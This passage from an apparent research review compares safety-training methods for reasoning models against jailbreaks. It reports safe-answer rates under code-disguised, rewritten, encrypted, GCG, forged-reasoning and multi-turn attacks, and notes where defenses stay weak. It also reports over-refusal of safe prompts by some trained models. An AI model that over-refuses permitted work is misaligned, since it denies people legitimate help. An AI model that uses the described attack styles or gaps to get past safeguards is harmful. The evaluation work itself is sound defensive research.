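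The Qwen3-4B model that Peng and colleagues trained with Llama prefixes also resisted prefixes from another model family. When its trace began with unsafe reasoning from R1-1.5B, a Qwen-family model, it gave safe answers 99.68% of the time. The version trained with R1-7B's prefixes had the same rate, while DAPO reached 80.21%. On Fortress, where the models wrote their own traces, the two RECAP versions scored 84.00% and 84.48%, and DAPO scored 74.45%.

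### Unfamiliar jailbreaks

The gains were smaller, though still substantial, when the form of the request changed. Peng and colleagues tested R1-8B on three attacks absent from RECAP's training: CodeAttack, which disguises requests as code to complete; ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and embeds them in harmless scenarios; and GCG, which adds characters optimized with access to the model's internals. The figures are percentages of safe answers.

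| Attack | No training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, string version | 29.81 | 63.08 | 84.81 |
| CodeAttack, list version | 21.92 | 57.12 | 81.92 |
| CodeAttack, stack version | 16.15 | 51.92 | 78.85 |
| ReNeLLM | 27.88 | 61.15 | 84.04 |
| GCG | 30.19 | 70.96 | 88.08 |

RECAP improved on DAPO by 17 to 27 points, but 12% to 21% of the attacks still worked. GCG comes closest to an adaptive attack, but in this test it targeted a compliant opening in the trace, which RECAP specifically trains models to overcome. An attacker who knew that might optimize for an unsafe answer instead.

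*STAR-S* tested the fine-tuning datasets on several of the same attacks, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Training | WildJailbreak | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon | Salad-Attack | ReNeLLM | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.40 | 6.41 | 3.80 | 26.20 | 26.15 | 19.04 |
| SafeChain | 97.85 | 11.92 | 6.39 | 50.20 | 16.15 | 17.69 |
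| STAR-1 | 77.20 | 61.99 | 12.88 | 73.40 | 50.00 | 99.23 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 98.05 | 93.98 | 42.45 | 91.40 | 91.15 | 100.00 |
| *STAR-S* | 98.40 | 95.83 | 94.76 | 93.60 | 92.88 | 99.42 |

SafeChain took its prompts from WildJailbreak, and its score on that attack more than doubled. Its average on the other five attacks rose only from 16% to 20%. This is the clearest example of a defense learning one style of attack, but the size of the contrast is uncertain because *Self-ReSET* reports a score of only 66.8% on WildJailbreak for a SafeChain version of Qwen3-8B.

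RealSafe-R1 generalized much better, except to CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request. RealSafe-R1's broad resistance may partly reflect the over-refusal that its smaller models showed on XSTest. *STAR-S* handled the encrypted requests far better than any other method in the table.

### What researchers have tested

The next table groups the evidence by degree of novelty. The values are percentages of safe or uncompromised responses, rounded to whole numbers, and ranges cover different models, attacks or studies. "Untested" means there is no known published result for that combination.

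| Method | New requests, known style | Prefixes from a new model | New channel | New form of argument | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain and STAR-1 | 61–100 | 47–88 | 0–24 on H-CoT | 6–99 | SafeChain: little gain under PAIR |
| RealSafe-R1 | 100 | 85 | Untested | 42–100 | Large gain under PAIR |
| *AdvChain* | 96–99 | 91, on prefixes built like its training data | Untested | 83–91 | Untested |
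| RECAP | 96–100 | 98–100 | 2–56 on H-CoT | 79–85 | 97 after two resets, 88 under GCG |
| *Self-ReSET* | 98–100 | Untested | 24–37 on H-CoT | 77–98 | Untested |
| Hierarchy training (IH-Challenge) | 95 | Untested | 100 on tool output, which may not be new | Improved on fake system messages | 88 against human attackers |
| Activation consistency training | 89–100 | 98–100, on the original model's traces | Untested | Covered only by the adaptive test | 67–100 on jailbreaks |
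| TRACER, trained on documents | 94 | Untested | 74–86 | 90 after rewording | 76 |

The weakest results are in the new-channel column, where several methods have no result. H-CoT changes the argument as well as the channel, so its low scores cannot be attributed to the channel alone. TRACER separates the two better by presenting the same misleading text through different channels, but its tasks are mathematics problems. A similar safety experiment would place the same forged reasoning in the trace, the user's message and a tool's output in turn, and compare the results.

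### Why scores from different studies cannot be ranked

A row of that table can show where a method is weak, but not that one method is better than another. Results for the untrained R1-8B model demonstrate the problem, since differences in safety training cannot affect them. The table gives the model's percentage of safe answers in four studies.

| Study | Main safety judge | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
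|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 57.8 | 24.4 | 60.8 |
| *Self-ReSET* | Llama-Guard 3 | 51.4 | 48.8 | 48.0 |
| SInternal | Llama-Guard 3 | 55.3 | 51.6 | 48.8 |
| *First Token Matters* | Llama-Guard 3 | 62.7 | 49.2 | – |

The same model scores about twice as high for safety on WildJailbreak in three of the studies as in the fourth. That gap of roughly 25 points exceeds RECAP's 16-point advantage over DAPO on the same test. Differences in the judge may partly explain the gap. The studies may also have used different WildJailbreak prompts, and *Self-ReSET* drew a random sample of 250. For Fortress, Peng and colleagues used a separate scoring guide for each prompt, while *Self-ReSET* used a general safety classifier.

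H-CoT scores also vary between studies. The original R1-14B gave safe answers 0% of the time in the SInternal study and 16% of the time in Zhou and colleagues' study. With SafeChain, the figures were 0% and 24%. Part of RECAP's much higher score in the second study could therefore come from an easier test or a more lenient judge.

Comparisons within a study are more dependable. Peng and colleagues had three automated judges rescore the 250 responses that their human annotators had rated. The judges' agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. RECAP led DAPO by 10.8 points in the human ratings and by 11.2 points in each automated judge's ratings.

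Rules for counting refusals also differ. R1-8B trained on STAR-1 failed to help with 25.2% of XSTest's safe prompts in *First Token Matters*, 21.6% in Peng and colleagues' study and 14.8% in *Self-ReSET*. *Self-ReSET* describes STAR-1 as including its 915 harmless companion examples, which are not in the original 1,000-example dataset, so the name "STAR-1" can refer to different training data.

Small samples add uncertainty. If H-CoT has 50 prompts and a model answers 25 of them safely, the 95% confidence interval for its safe-response rate runs from about 37% to 63%. Many of the differences in Zhou and colleagues' H-CoT results are much smaller than that range.

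Most of the tests, including all the H-CoT tests above, also use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models recognize disguised requests more often, but they may also follow complicated arguments more faithfully, so it is unclear whether their results would be better or worse.

### Longer conversations and commercial models

Attacks spread over several turns also test the defenses on a new channel. SafeChain's models remained vulnerable to these attacks, but a comparison with the original R1 models in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* suggests some benefit. Across the 7, 8 and 14 billion-parameter models, harmful responses fell from 15 of 30 cases to 8 of 30. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time, so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established.

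*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) combines H-CoT with ActorAttack, a collection of multi-turn attacks, in one benchmark. Running both on the same models with the same scoring rules would avoid many of the problems of comparing results across papers. It would also show whether a defense against forged reasoning helps when an attacker reaches the harmful request gradually through conversation.

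*aiXamine* (2026) offers broader but less specific evidence on commercial models. It tested OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models through their ordinary interfaces, and compared each model's best and worst categories within each group of tests. The average gap was 47 points for jailbreak resistance and 16.8 for general safety alignment, so a model's average score can hide a serious weakness against one type of attack.

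*aiXamine* interprets this unevenness as a form of overfitting, in which safety training increases refusals in familiar situations without teaching the model to handle new ones. That fits SafeChain's results on WildJailbreak and elsewhere. But the companies do not publish their full training data, so outside testers cannot tell which attacks were familiar. Some categories may also be harder than others, and a model could do worse on them even if its training had covered every category equally.
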